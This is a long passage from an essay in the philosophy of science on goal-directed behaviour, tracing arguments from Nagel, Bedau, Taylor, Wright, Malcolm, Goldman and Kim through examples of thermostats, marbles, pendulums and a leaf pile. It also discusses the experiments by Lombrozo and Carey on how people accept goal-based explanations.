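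We could weaken the definition and say that a system has a goal if it would maintain G in milder conditions. This works for the heater, which would keep the room warm if it were 40°F outside. The cat is a harder case because, although it would catch a mouse if one were there, it would also drink a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching at the hole to get cream. Scheffler used the cat as an objection to Braithwaite, but it would also be a problem for this weaker version of Nagel's definition.

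Wright also objects to Nagel's requirement that the system be deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same later states. An animal could choose at random between several routes to food and still reach it. Its behaviour would be plastic and persistent, even though no causal law determined which route it took.

Suppose the thermostat turns on the heater up to five minutes after the room falls below 66°F, and that the length of the delay is truly random, like the timing of an atom's decay. On a 40°F day the room then never gets colder than about 65°F. We can still explain why it stays warm, but no law determines whether the heater comes on at 7:18 or 7:20. Hempel and Oppenheim restricted their essay to deterministic laws, so their model doesn't cover exactly when the heater comes on. Nagel could probably have allowed probabilistic laws without giving up much else. Wright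 went further and argued that a goal-based description can't have the same content as a deterministic causal one, since it could be true in a world where the causal one was false.

### The marble in the bowl

The behaviour of a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. The marble rolls to the bottom from any side, and it still gets there if someone knocks it on the way down. A pendulum slowed by friction likewise comes to rest at its lowest point. Hardly anyone thinks either has a goal. Nagel admitted that his two behavioural tests fit "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

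Nagel rejected the response that marbles do have goals, because the concept of a goal would then apply to almost everything and no longer distinguish anything. Bedau added that broken systems would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat is stuck in the "off" position on a 40°F day, the room returns to 40°F after every disturbance, so 40°F would be the system's goal.

Another response is that a system has a goal only relative to someone's interest in it. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms have goals although nobody is interested in them, and that people's interest in whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give it a goal. Virgo and colleagues' observer-chosen "good set" is a more recent idea related to the interest-based view.

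Nagel relied instead on the independence of the variables. When a pendulum hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the force that pulls the bob back along its arc is mg sin θ, where m is the bob's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The laws of mechanics therefore allow only one force at each angle. In the heated room, by contrast, the heater may be on or off at any given rate of heat loss. Nagel's wording leaves unclear which variables must be independent, and Bedau tests five versions of the condition.

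### Rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums

Requiring at least two independent variables to govern a goal-directed system would exclude an ideal marble or pendulum, which gravity alone governs, but it would still admit pendulums that have no goal. For example, the bob might hang from a rubber band whose length changes with air temperature, or the pendulum might hang from a balloon that rises and falls with atmospheric pressure, slightly changing the gravity on the bob. Most real pendulums also meet the requirement, since air resistance and wear affect them as well as gravity.

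Requiring at least two independent restoring forces would exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums, because their extra variable doesn't help to bring the bob back, but it wouldn't exclude every pendulum. The blood meets this condition, because the kidneys and muscles both restore the concentration. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it also meets the condition, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob towards its resting point, but adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal either.

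Gravity and the magnet don't really work together, so the next version requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood and not directly to each other.

Another approach requires the disturbing variables to be independent of the restoring ones. All of the pendulums fail this test, because the force that pulls the bob back depends on how far something has pushed it. But healthy kidneys fail it too, because they remove more water when the animal drinks. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield made this criticism of Nagel in *Teleology* (1976). A system that maintains its goal has to match its responses to disturbances, so the condition excludes the systems that Nagel wanted to include.

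### Nagel's answer and the shattered bowl

In 1977, Nagel answered that the disturbing and restoring variables must be independent of each other, except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the linkage opens the valve.

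In a simple governor, light arms of length L hinged at the spindle make an angle φ with it, given by cos φ = g/(ω²L), where ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With arms 0.3 metres long, the angle is about 34° at 60 turns a minute and 53° at 70. The laws of mechanics fix this relation between the angle and the spindle's speed, but the spindle turns with the engine only because someone has connected them. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any angle of the arms. Nagel concluded that the connection between the engine's speed and the governor's response belongs to this particular system, unlike the connection between a pendulum's angle and the force on its bob.

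Bedau replies by imagining the bowl shattered. A marble on a flat table can be any distance from its starting point without any force pulling it back, so no law of nature connects a marble's displacement with a restoring force in general. The bowl's shape creates that connection, much as the linkage does in the engine, so the marble in an intact bowl satisfies Nagel's revised condition. The pile of leaves in the eddy also satisfies it, because the pile stops re-forming when someone takes down the wall.

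Nagel might have replied that a disconnected governor still responds to the speed of its own spindle, whereas a broken bowl does nothing. But this reply would not exclude the magnetic pendulum, because its magnet still attracts steel when moved to another room.

Bedau also considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's proposal that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. He answers with a deliberately absurd machine in which a steel bob hangs on a rubber band below a balloon, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature of the rubber. The connections are complicated, but the machine has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum.

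These examples are effective against conditions that count variables or measure complexity, but less effective against the idea that a goal requires negative feedback. Bedau says in a note that similar conclusions apply to accounts based on internal structure, but none of his pendulums has a part that detects how far the bob is from a set position and triggers a correction. To defeat the feedback account, he would need a device that had such a part but clearly lacked a goal.

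### Bedau's condition that the end be good

Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody. A woodpecker benefits from its search for grubs, and people benefit from a steam engine that runs at a steady speed.

Bedau supports this with two examples in which something benefits from the marble's behavior. In one, an animal keeps its balance by means of a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as it did before, but it now contributes to a goal, the animal's balance or the people's measurement. Bedau argues that the marble doesn't acquire this role merely by belonging to a more complex system, because a marble and bowl could be part of a complex solar system without acquiring one.

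In his sense, one thing can be good for another only if the beneficiary has interests of its own that don't depend on how much anyone else values it. Water is good for a plant because the plant can flourish or wither. Water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. The eddy behind the wall and the pile of leaves have no interests either.

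A thermostat in a family's house easily meets the condition. If the family moves out and leaves the heating on, nobody benefits, but the heater still seems to come on to keep the house warm. Bedau's notes allow for such cases, because it can be enough that an appropriate person, here the one who installed the thermostat, believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

Suppose a building collapses, and in the rubble a metal strip happens to touch a live wire whenever the air is cold, which turns on a heater in a sealed cellar. The arrangement keeps the cellar near 68°F, although nobody designed it or benefits from it. On Bedau's account, it has no goal. Rosenblueth and his co-authors would call its behaviour teleological, because a measured error controls it. People's intuitions probably differ, so the case doesn't give Bedau the clear counterexample he needs against the feedback account.

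If a cat sleeps in the cellar all winter, it benefits from the warmth. A hedgehog in the pile of leaves benefits from the eddy in the same way. Bedau treats value only as a necessary condition for having a goal, so he doesn't have to say that the heater or the eddy has gained one. But he still needs a further condition to distinguish the hedgehog's leaves from the animal's organ of balance. Presumably, the benefit would have to help explain why the system is there or why it works as it does.

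Bedau leaves open whether values exist independently of observers or people project them onto the world. If people project them, on his account they project goals too, and the goals of undiscovered organisms would again depend on someone's attitudes. That would weaken his objection to observer-dependent goals.

Value also matters for Nagel's translation. If Bedau is right, a statement about the heater's goal implies something about who benefits from the warmth, or who was expected to benefit and by whom. A list of temperatures, thresholds and physical laws doesn't contain that information, but we don't need it to deduce that the heater switches on at 7:17. The heater comes on at the same moment in the family's house, in the empty house and, given the same figures, in the sealed cellar. Value may determine whether we should call the warm room a goal, and may help explain why someone installed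 the thermostat, but it doesn't improve the explanation of the switching.

Both Nagel and Bedau assume that the marble has no goal. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, replies that it has one to a slight degree. He quotes Nagel's admission that the behaviour of a pendulum might have counted as goal-directed before Newton, and points out that the pendulum didn't change when Newton explained it. On this view, pendulums are not counterexamples. Nagel's worry that the concept would apply to almost everything also becomes less serious, because a concept can apply to everything in different degrees, as temperature does. But we would need a way to measure how much more goal-directed a thermostat is than a marble.

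## 1964 to 1976: laws that mention the goal itself

Nagel held that any statement about a goal has the same content as some statement about causes and conditions. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 essay) argued that this could turn out to be false for animals and people, because the most basic laws of their behaviour might mention goals. In the 1970s, Larry Wright reworked Taylor's idea into a two-line definition that many philosophers of biology still build on.

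### Charles Taylor's laws

Taylor's target was behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what animals and people do by links between stimuli and responses. A behaviourist law takes the form "when this stimulus occurs, that movement follows". Taylor considered laws of a different form:

If a system and its surroundings are in a state in which behaviour B is required for goal G, then B occurs.

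One law of this form can cover many movements. Sommerhoff's rat, which swims to its food if the maze is flooded, might also run down a short corridor if it is clear and take a longer route if it is blocked. A behaviourist has to explain how training in one movement carries over to the others. On Taylor's proposal, the rat simply does whatever is required to reach the food.

Such a law doesn't require future causes. Once someone has blocked the short corridor, the long route is the only way to the food. This is true before the rat sets off, even if someone removes the food before the rat arrives.

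Taylor also thought the law was empirical. An experimenter can inspect the maze and work out that only the long route leads to the food before putting the rat in. If the rat then pushes against the barrier until it is exhausted, the law is false of that rat. By contrast, "the rat ran there because it had an urge to run there" explains nothing if the only evidence of the urge is that the rat ran there.

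The controversial part of the claim is that some of these laws might be basic, meaning they can't be deduced from more general laws. Galileo's law of falling bodies isn't basic, since it follows from Newton's laws. A mechanist can accept that a goal law is true of rats, but expects to deduce it from laws that don't mention goals. If Taylor's laws are basic, no such deduction exists, so the two views are rivals.

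Taylor contrasted basic goal laws, which favour one result, with Newton's law of inertia. Under Newton's law, a body that nothing acts on keeps moving in a straight line, whatever its direction or destination. If an animal had a basic tendency to reach G, we would need to explain any failure to reach G, but not the tendency itself.

He argued that behaviourist theories had failed to account for human behaviour, but he thought the evidence was too weak to decide between laws that mention the goal and mechanistic laws. A different mechanistic theory might still succeed.

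The law also has to allow for mistakes. The gardener who rakes through the leaves for a ring that is in her coat pocket isn't doing what is required to find it. We could say instead that B occurs when the agent thinks B is required, but then the law applies only to creatures with something like beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett based a theory of goals on Taylor's book and treats belief and desire as part of it. Both concepts apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and only in weaker forms to some simpler animals.

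### Noble's objection and Taylor's reply

Denis Noble, an Oxford physiologist, criticised Taylor's argument in 1967. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022), he recalls that Taylor's position seemed to require a gap between behaviour and physiology, which Noble found hard to accept.

Suppose the rat takes the short corridor on Monday and the long one on Tuesday because someone put up a barrier overnight. The barrier makes the two days physically different, and by the time the rat turns, its brain differs too. We can describe Tuesday's whole physical state, E, without calling anything a goal. If Taylor's law is true, it is also true that the rat takes the long route whenever the state is E. The goal law would lack a counterpart of this kind only if the rat behaved differently on two physically identical days.

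Taylor replied that he didn't need a physical gap. Suppose researchers match each behaviour in a series with a neural state. The behaviours might form a pattern that explains them, such as each being the way to the food on that day, while the neural states form no pattern of their own. Then only the higher level would explain the behaviours, even though each one had a matching neural state.

Noble answered that this reply made the dispute conceptual instead of empirical. He seems mostly right. If both sides agree that every behaviour has a neural counterpart, they can't settle the matter by finding another counterpart. They have to decide whether a patternless list of neural states counts as an explanation. But researchers could discover whether the list is patternless.

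The reply also weakens Taylor's claim. If each neural state produces its movement according to ordinary physical laws, the goal law may be useful, and perhaps indispensable to us, but it isn't basic in the sense that made it a rival to mechanism. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, who ran seminars with Noble in the 1980s, found it increasingly hard to think of cases in which explanations by intentions competed with other kinds of explanation for the same fact. Norman Malcolm had argued in 1968 that they do compete.

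Noble tells a story about squid that fits her view. The zoologist J. Z. Young discovered the squid's giant nerve fibre, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out how a nerve impulse travels. When they won the Nobel Prize in 1963, Young reportedly remarked that this was like giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. Young thought the fibre existed because squid need to escape quickly from predators. He was trying to explain why squid have such a thick fibre, which is a different question from how an impulse travels along it, so the two explanations are compatible.

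### The goal law applied to the thermostat

Taylor's law for the heater would be that it comes on whenever this is required to keep the room between 66°F and 70°F or to return it to that range. The mechanistic law is that the heater comes on when the metal strip in the thermostat cools below 66°F. On an ordinary day, both laws correctly predict when the heater comes on, so we need unusual situations to tell them apart.

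| Situation | Prediction of the goal law | What the heater does |
|---|---|---|
| 40°F outside, room cools below 66°F | Comes on | Comes on |
| 40°F outside, room at 69°F, ice pack on the thermostat | Stays off | Comes on |
| 40°F outside, room at 60°F, warm lamp beside the thermostat | Comes on | Stays off |
| 10°F outside, room cools below 66°F | Stays off | Comes on |

With the ice pack in place, the heater takes the room above 70°F in about six minutes and keeps heating it. The prediction for the 10°F day depends on what "required" means. If it only means that the room can't return to the band without B, then everything is required that day, including the heater's staying off, because the room can't return whatever happens. To avoid this, we have to add that B would bring the room back. The heater can't do that at 10°F, so under this definition its coming on isn't required, yet it comes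 on anyway.

The mechanistic law is right in all four rows. It also explains why the goal law works on ordinary days, when the strip is at about the same temperature as the room and the heater is powerful enough. So the goal law for thermostats isn't basic. Taylor suggested only that some living things might have basic goal laws, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows how to test such a claim. We would look for situations in which the goal law and the suspected mechanism predict different behaviour, then see which prediction is correct.

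Taylor's reply to Noble doesn't support the goal law here either. We can say what the internal states of different kinds of thermostat have in common without mentioning a goal. The states may look disordered, because one thermostat has a bent strip, another a tilted tube of mercury and a third a change in electrical resistance, but they all occur when the thermostat cools past its threshold.

The gardener is a better case for Taylor. She may rake the leaves, sweep them up by hand or pay a neighbour to do it. Her arm movements and her conversation with the neighbour seem to have nothing in common except that each is a way to clear the lawn.

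### Wright's two conditions

Wright started from Taylor's account and modified it. Taylor's word "required" is too strong for many everyday cases. A cat that can leave through a door or a window isn't required to use either, but when it walks to the door it may still be doing so in order to get out. On Wright's analysis, S does B for the sake of G if:

1. B tends to bring about G
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

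The second condition adds what Wright had found missing from attempts to translate goals into other terms. He had pointed out that "John went to the store to get some bread" means more than that he went to the store and got some bread. On the new analysis, the extra meaning is that he went because going there is a way to get bread.

The same condition deals with several cases that had troubled earlier definitions. Wright noted that a lump of clay dropped from a given place would hit the same spot whether the air was still or two currents cancelled each other out, so its fall is plastic by Braithwaite's minimal test. But the clay doesn't fall because falling takes it to that spot, so it fails Wright's second condition. A fish struggling in an inescapable net meets the condition, because struggling tends to free fish from things that hold them. A search for the philosopher's stone is still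 a problem, since no kind of search tends to find something that doesn't exist, and we have to appeal to what the searcher believes.

The marble in the bowl also fails, because although rolling down the side tends to bring it to the bottom, that isn't why it rolls. If we put a barrier halfway down, the marble rolls into it every time we let go. But a cat would probably give up eventually if pawing at a door never worked, and it paws at doors partly because that has worked before.

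The thermostat behaves like the marble in this respect. If someone connects its wires to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the contact still closes at 66°F, and the room gets colder. Nothing in the thermostat responds to whether closing the contact tends to warm the room. Wright's second condition is true of the heater only because the people who designed and installed the system knew what a heater does. On this analysis, the goal explains why the thermostat is wired as it is, but it explains the switching at 7:17 only indirectly.

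The accidental thermostat in the sealed cellar has no such history, so it has no goal on Wright's account or Bedau's. Some who accept Wright's basic idea would disagree. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, describes a "Taylor/Wright account" in which a fact about what causes what is itself a cause of the behaviour. He then removes the historical part, so that a system's goals depend only on its present internal organisation and on general facts about causes and chances. If the accidental thermostat had the same organisation as a manufactured one, it would have the same goals. On Koons's version, we can identify a system's goals without knowing where it came from, but we can no longer use the designer to distinguish a thermostat from a marble.

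### The stick and the sheltering pile

A standard counterexample to Wright's analysis is a stick that drifts against a rock in a stream. The stick disturbs the flow of water and creates a backwash, which pins the stick against the rock. So creating the backwash tends to keep the stick pinned. The stick also still creates the backwash because doing so has kept it pinned, as it would otherwise have floated away. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but hardly anyone thinks the stick creates the backwash in order to stay where it is.

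A pile of leaves can also meet Wright's conditions without a wall or an eddy. Suppose a pile in the open is large enough to slow the wind around it. Lying in a heap keeps most of the leaves out of the wind, and they are still in a heap at noon because it sheltered them all morning. By Wright's conditions, the leaves lie in a heap for the sake of being out of the wind.

This pile would not recover from a kick, because scattered leaves no longer shelter one another and nothing brings them back together. It therefore meets Wright's conditions but lacks the persistence that Nagel required. The reverse is true of the marble. A definition that required both persistence and Wright's conditions would exclude this pile and the marble, but it might still admit a pile that sheltered its leaves and re-formed in an eddy.

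Wright could object that the pile's tendency to give shelter doesn't explain why the leaves are there at noon, and that we should cite only the state of the pile a moment earlier. But he explains eyes in the same way, by saying that animals have them now because eyes helped their ancestors to see. If the pile's past effects can't explain its present state, it is hard to see why the past effects of eyes should explain why animals have them now.

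Christopher Boorse gave a similar counterexample in 1976. A hose leaks poisonous gas, and the scientist who would have repaired it breathes the gas and faints. The leak continues because it releases gas, but releasing gas isn't what the leak is for.

One response is to require natural selection, which rules out sticks and leaf piles because they do not inherit their features from ancestors that reproduced more successfully than their rivals. According to Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, many followers of Wright add this requirement for biological functions to avoid an absurd spread of goals in nature. He thinks it excludes some genuine functions, and a theory that relies on it needs a separate rule for thermostats and other artefacts.

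Capraru's alternative uses what he calls a homestate, a target state that a system tends towards partly because it adjusts to its circumstances. For a pigeon that corrects its flight after a storm blows it off course, home is a homestate. A thing has a function if it came to exist because earlier things of its kind had a certain effect that helped whatever produced them reach its homestates. Thermostats have a function because earlier ones kept rooms warm for the people who made and used them. The stick has no function because nothing that adjusts in this way put it against the rock.

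This gives the right result for the stick, but it depends on a clear difference between adjusting and merely being pushed back. A displaced marble also moves in whichever direction takes it to the bottom. Capraru has to solve the problem Nagel faced to explain why that isn't an adjustment.

Andrew Woodfield proposed bringing in the welfare of the organism, an idea Koons also discusses. Sticks and leaves have no welfare, so they are no longer counterexamples. But, like Bedau's appeal to value, the proposal does not help explain the switching at 7:17.

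### What people accept

According to Wright's analysis of functions, a feature is there for the sake of an effect if it has that effect and is there because it does. Philosophers usually test such analyses against their own intuitions, but Lombrozo and Carey (2006) tested this one on students in five experiments, reported in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*.

In the first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three short stories. In one, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and they like large caves because they echo. In the "design" version, she enlarges the caves to make them echo. In the "unaware" version, she enlarges them because she notices that large caves are popular, but she doesn't realise that the echoes are the reason. In the "accident" version, she enlarges them by mistake while making them safer. Other stories were about artefacts,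 such as satellite dishes, and animal parts, such as cats' ears. The students then judged several answers to a question such as "Why are Sally's caves large?" The goal-based answer was that larger caves produce audible echoes.

| Version | Accepted the goal-based answer | Accepted "that's the way Sally wanted them" or similar | Accepted the mechanistic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 86% | 89% | 100% |
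| Unaware | 50% | 92% | 92% |
| Accident | 17% | 17% | 97% |

The low figure for accidents supports Wright, because in those stories the useful effect plays no part in producing the feature. But the "unaware" stories also meet Wright's conditions, and only half of the students accepted the goal-based answer there. It made no significant difference whether the story was about a cave, a cat or a satellite dish. In every version, most students also accepted the mechanistic answer, so they didn't treat the two kinds of explanation as incompatible.

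The second experiment checked whether students had misunderstood the "unaware" stories. Thirty-two students read two of them, including one about Fred, a genetic engineer who breeds weed-eating gophers with pointy claws. In 81% of cases, they agreed that the feature would probably not have been chosen without its useful effect, but they accepted the goal-based explanation in only 53%. This means many students rejected the explanation even though they understood that the effect mattered.

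In the third experiment, 36 students read about an animal whose feature had arisen through natural selection or selective breeding. In one story, lemurs had large eyes because these were better for catching bugs in dim light. Of the students who read about natural selection, 94% accepted the goal-based answer, compared with 78% of those who read about breeding. People therefore don't seem to need a designer to accept a goal-based explanation. With only 18 students in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

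Lombrozo and Carey suspected that the "unaware" stories seemed too much like isolated flukes. In the fourth experiment, half of 72 participants read a single such story, while the others first read two similar stories about the same person. The goal-based answer was accepted by 58% of the first group (21 people) and 81% of the second (29 people). Repeating the accident stories for another 18 people had no such effect, and only three of them accepted the goal-based answer. This makes it less likely that people had just become used to hearing about useful effects.

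The fifth experiment examined individual differences among 36 students. Those who accepted the goal-based answer to one "unaware" story rated a second, similar story as more plausible than the others did (6.2 versus 5.5 out of 7). This is the weakest of the five results because the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

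Lombrozo and Carey concluded that most people accept a goal-based explanation of a feature when the feature's effect helped to bring it about and the process fits a predictable pattern. They suggested that explanations serve to pick out information useful for predicting and changing things in future. Someone who knows that the heater comes on to keep the room warm can predict that it will come on after a window is opened, even without knowing anything about metal strips.

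The stick and the sheltering pile may meet both of these conditions, since any suitable stick or pile would behave the same way. If so, people should accept that the leaves lie in a heap to stay out of the wind, though it seems doubtful that they would. The experiments didn't include cases like this. Their questions were also about why things have certain features, so the results may not apply to single events such as the switching at 7:17.

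An explanation isn't necessarily correct because people accept it. In studies by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen, young children preferred to say that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. Kelemen and colleagues later found, in 2013, that even professional physical scientists accepted more unfounded goal-based explanations when they had to answer quickly. Emily Liquin and Lombrozo reported in 2018 that people rely heavily on how well a feature's form suits its supposed function, and that a good fit makes them more likely to accept scientifically unfounded explanations. That complicates the earlier finding, because someone who judges by fit may accept a goal-based explanation without considering whether the effect helped to produce the feature.

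## 1968 to 1989: whether two explanations of one fact can both be complete

When Lombrozo and Carey told students about caves that Sally had enlarged for their echoes, most of the students accepted both a goal-based and a mechanistic explanation. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), the philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that we can't accept both for human movements. He claimed that if a physiologist could fully explain how a man's body went up a ladder, it would be false that the man climbed it to get his hat. Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that both explanations could be true. In 1989, Jaegwon Kim drew from their dispute a principle about all events, including the heater's switching at 7:17.

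### Malcolm's man on the ladder

The wind has blown a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. Malcolm imagined a neurophysiological theory that could explain every movement of the human body except those that outside forces produce. No such theory existed, but more and more people expected one. He gave the name "mechanism" to the view that such a theory is true. His argument has six steps:

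1. Suppose mechanism is true. Then the state of the man's nervous system, together with general laws, is enough to produce each of his movements.
2. The theory deals only with states of the nervous system. It has no place for desires, intentions or goals.
3. So, given those neural states, the man would have moved up the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
4. An intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
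5. So the man's intention did not cause his movements.
6. It is therefore false that he climbed the ladder to get his hat, and the same reasoning applies to every goal-based explanation of a human movement.

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. A theory can leave something out without showing that it makes no difference. We deduced the switching at 7:17 from the law of cooling and the thermostat's threshold without mentioning the metal strip, but it doesn't follow that the heater would have come on even if the strip hadn't bent.

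Malcolm considered several ways to resist step 3. One is to say that the man's intention is the neural state that moves him, so he couldn't have had the state without the intention. Malcolm answered that this isn't a meaningful hypothesis, because it makes no sense to look for an intention at some place in the brain. Another is to say that the neural state causes both the intention and the climbing, so without the intention there would have been no climbing either. Malcolm objected that the link between intending and doing would then be an accident of nature. We could then conceive of a world in which people always did what they intended not to do, which he thought absurd.

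Malcolm also compared the man with someone who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. Turning the knob had nothing to do with the door's opening, so we can't say that he opened it. If another mechanism turned the knob, we can't say that he turned the knob either. Malcolm then supposed that the neurophysiological theory fully explains the motion of the man's hand, and asked whether we can still say that he moved it. He admitted that this case is different, because a man doesn't normally do something else in order to move his hand, so there is no action for the neural machinery to bypass.

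The comparison is also weak because the imagined theory doesn't imply that neural states are independent of intentions. In Malcolm's version, the man fails to open the door because the mechanism runs independently of anything he does. If turning the knob switched the mechanism on, as it might in a building with powered doors, he would open the door, and a full account of the mechanism wouldn't make this false.

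Malcolm rejected the view that both explanations are true but the neural one is more basic, because the general statements behind them differ. A law that connects a neural state with a movement could turn out to be false. But suppose a man wants his hat, believes he must climb a ladder to get it, and has nothing to prevent or deter him. He has a ladder, isn't afraid of heights and doesn't expect anyone to take the ladder away while he is on the roof. If he still doesn't climb, we conclude that he didn't really want the hat. The statement that such a man will climb is therefore true because of what "want" means, and Malcolm argued that such a truth can't depend on how nerves happen to work.

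This seems right about the general statement, but it doesn't settle what a particular explanation depends on. It is also true by definition that a working thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls below its lower threshold. Whether the box on the wall is a working thermostat still depends on its strip and its wiring. In the same way, whether this man wants his hat may depend on the state of his brain.

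Malcolm concluded that if mechanism is true, nobody has desires or intentions, so nobody can assert anything, including that mechanism is true. He accepted that this doesn't show mechanism to be false. In a postscript he also admitted that he hadn't proved that the same movements can't have two complete explanations. He hoped the paper would provoke a convincing defence of the view that they can.

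### Goldman's lawful connection

Goldman agreed that a cause must be necessary for its effect, except when the effect has another sufficient cause. But he denied that desires become unnecessary once neural states are sufficient. Suppose it is a law of nature that a man has a certain desire and belief exactly when his nervous system is in a certain state. The neural state is then sufficient for his climbing. But if he hadn't had the desire, he wouldn't have been in that state and wouldn't have climbed, so step 3 of Malcolm's argument is false in this case.

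For example, a thermostat could have a sealed, rigid bulb of gas in place of the metal strip, and a switch that closes when the pressure in the bulb drops far enough. The volume and amount of gas stay the same, so the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature. If the pressure is 100 kilopascals at 70°F, it is about 99.2 at 66°F. We can explain why the switch closed by citing the fall in either the pressure or the temperature of the gas. The low pressure was sufficient to close the switch, but the switch wouldn't have closed at 7:17 if the gas had stayed warm.

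Malcolm had claimed that the two kinds of explanation could never both hold, so Goldman only had to describe a possible situation in which they did. People's desires may not actually match neural states so neatly. Malcolm's worry about accidents of nature also applies here, since the law could perhaps have paired the state that makes people climb with the intention not to climb. But we can answer this with his own point about meaning, because we wouldn't call a state an intention not to climb if it regularly led people up ladders.

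### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

In *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), Kim argued that Goldman had described an unstable situation. His principle of explanatory exclusion is that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. In the abstract of *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), a Spanish version of the paper, he answered Malcolm's question with a qualified yes. The same behaviour can have both a goal-based and a mechanistic explanation, but at least one will be incomplete or depend on the other.

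Kim found Goldman's situation puzzling. If the desire and the neural state are each sufficient for the climbing, then the climbing has more causes than it needs. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a standard example is the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment. It would be very odd if every action were like that. Someone might reply that a law connects the desire to the neural state, whereas the assassins act separately. But the more we rely on that law, the less reason we have to call the two explanations independent.

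It is also unclear why we should count two sufficient causes. If two things can't occur without each other, they might be parts of a single sufficient cause. And if a desire moves an arm, it must do so through the nerves, so its power to move the arm depends on theirs.

We can answer the same questions for the gas thermostat. If a little gas leaks from the bulb, the pressure drops and the switch closes even though the room is still at 70°F. So the pressure works the switch, and the temperature matters because it changes the pressure. The explanation by temperature is correct, but it depends on the explanation by pressure.

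These puzzles rest on a general view of explanation. Moore's *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016) reports that Kim held an explanation to be correct only if what it cites stands in some objective relation to the event, and that causation is the most important such relation. If explanations follow causes, and an event has only one sufficient cause at a time, then it has only one complete and independent explanation. Kim also appealed to simplicity. Most people agree that we shouldn't accept more explanations than we need, but it is hard to say when we have enough. Kim held that one complete explanation of an event is enough.

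He distinguished this claim about which explanations can be correct together from a claim about what a person may accept. Someone with two explanations of an event that both seem complete has a problem, as does someone with none, because she still needs to find out how the two are related.

### How two explanations can coexist

Kim went through the possible relations between two explanations of one event and argued that none allows both explanations to be complete and independent. The examples in the table use the heater.

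| Relation | Example | Kim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both cite the same cause | The contact closed; the event that the family heard as a click occurred | One cause under two descriptions, so not independent |
| One depends on the other | The gas in the bulb cooled; its pressure fell | Not independent |
| Each gives part of the cause | The dial was at 68°F; the strip was just below 66°F | Neither is complete |
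| They cite different links in one chain | The room lost heat through its walls; the strip bent | The earlier cause works through the later one, so not independent |
| The event is overdetermined | Two thermostats, either of which can turn on the heater, closed at the same moment | Arguably neither is complete without the other |

Overdetermination is the hardest case for Kim. If two thermostats close at the same time, each is sufficient to turn on the heater, and neither works through the other. Kim suggested that an explanation citing only one of them is incomplete, but he was also willing to exempt such cases from the principle. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, points out that if "complete" means citing a sufficient cause, both explanations are complete, leaving Kim only the exemption. But then a defender of goal-based explanations could claim the same exemption for every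 human action. Beakley adopts Ned Block's remedy, which is to allow occasional overdetermination but rule out the systematic kind.

Systematic overdetermination isn't always absurd, however. Engineers sometimes install two sensors so that a system keeps working if one fails, and two identical thermostats on the same wall might close together every day. The objection to it in human action must therefore be that nothing suggests our bodies have a spare set of causes for every movement.

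### Three senses of "complete"

Kim deliberately left "complete" undefined and hoped his examples would make its meaning clear. Beakley finds that Kim usually meant an explanation that cites a sufficient cause, meaning conditions that guarantee the event. On that reading, the principle is a substantial claim, because we can at least describe an event that has two such explanations.

In a stricter sense, a complete explanation cites everything that contributed to the event. Beakley notes that there can be only one full list of contributing factors, so the principle becomes true by definition. The principle alone therefore cannot exclude the goal from the explanation. We would have to show on other grounds that the goal did not contribute to the event.

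An explanation can also be complete because it fully answers one question, and questions are often narrower than they seem. Someone who asks why the heater came on at 7:17 may want to know why it came on then rather than later, or why the heater came on rather than the air conditioner. Philosophers call questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" contrastive, and Bas van Fraassen made them central to his account of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A good answer identifies a difference that made P happen instead of Q, and can leave out whatever would have been the same in both cases.

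| Question about the heater | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did it come on at 7:17 rather than 7:13? | It was 40°F outside rather than 30°F |
| Why did it come on at 7:17 rather than 7:37? | The dial was at 68°F rather than 64°F |
| Why did it come on just below 66°F rather than stay off? | The strip bent far enough to close the contact |
| Why did the heater come on rather than the air conditioner? | The installer wired the thermostat to the heater because the family wanted a warm room |

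The answer about the dial assumes that the lower threshold is always two degrees below the setting. With the dial at 64°F, the heater would not turn on until the room reached 62°F, at about 7:37. None of the four answers gives a sufficient cause, but each can satisfy the person who asked. People who give different answers from the table don't disagree, because they are answering different questions.

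### Salmon's balloon

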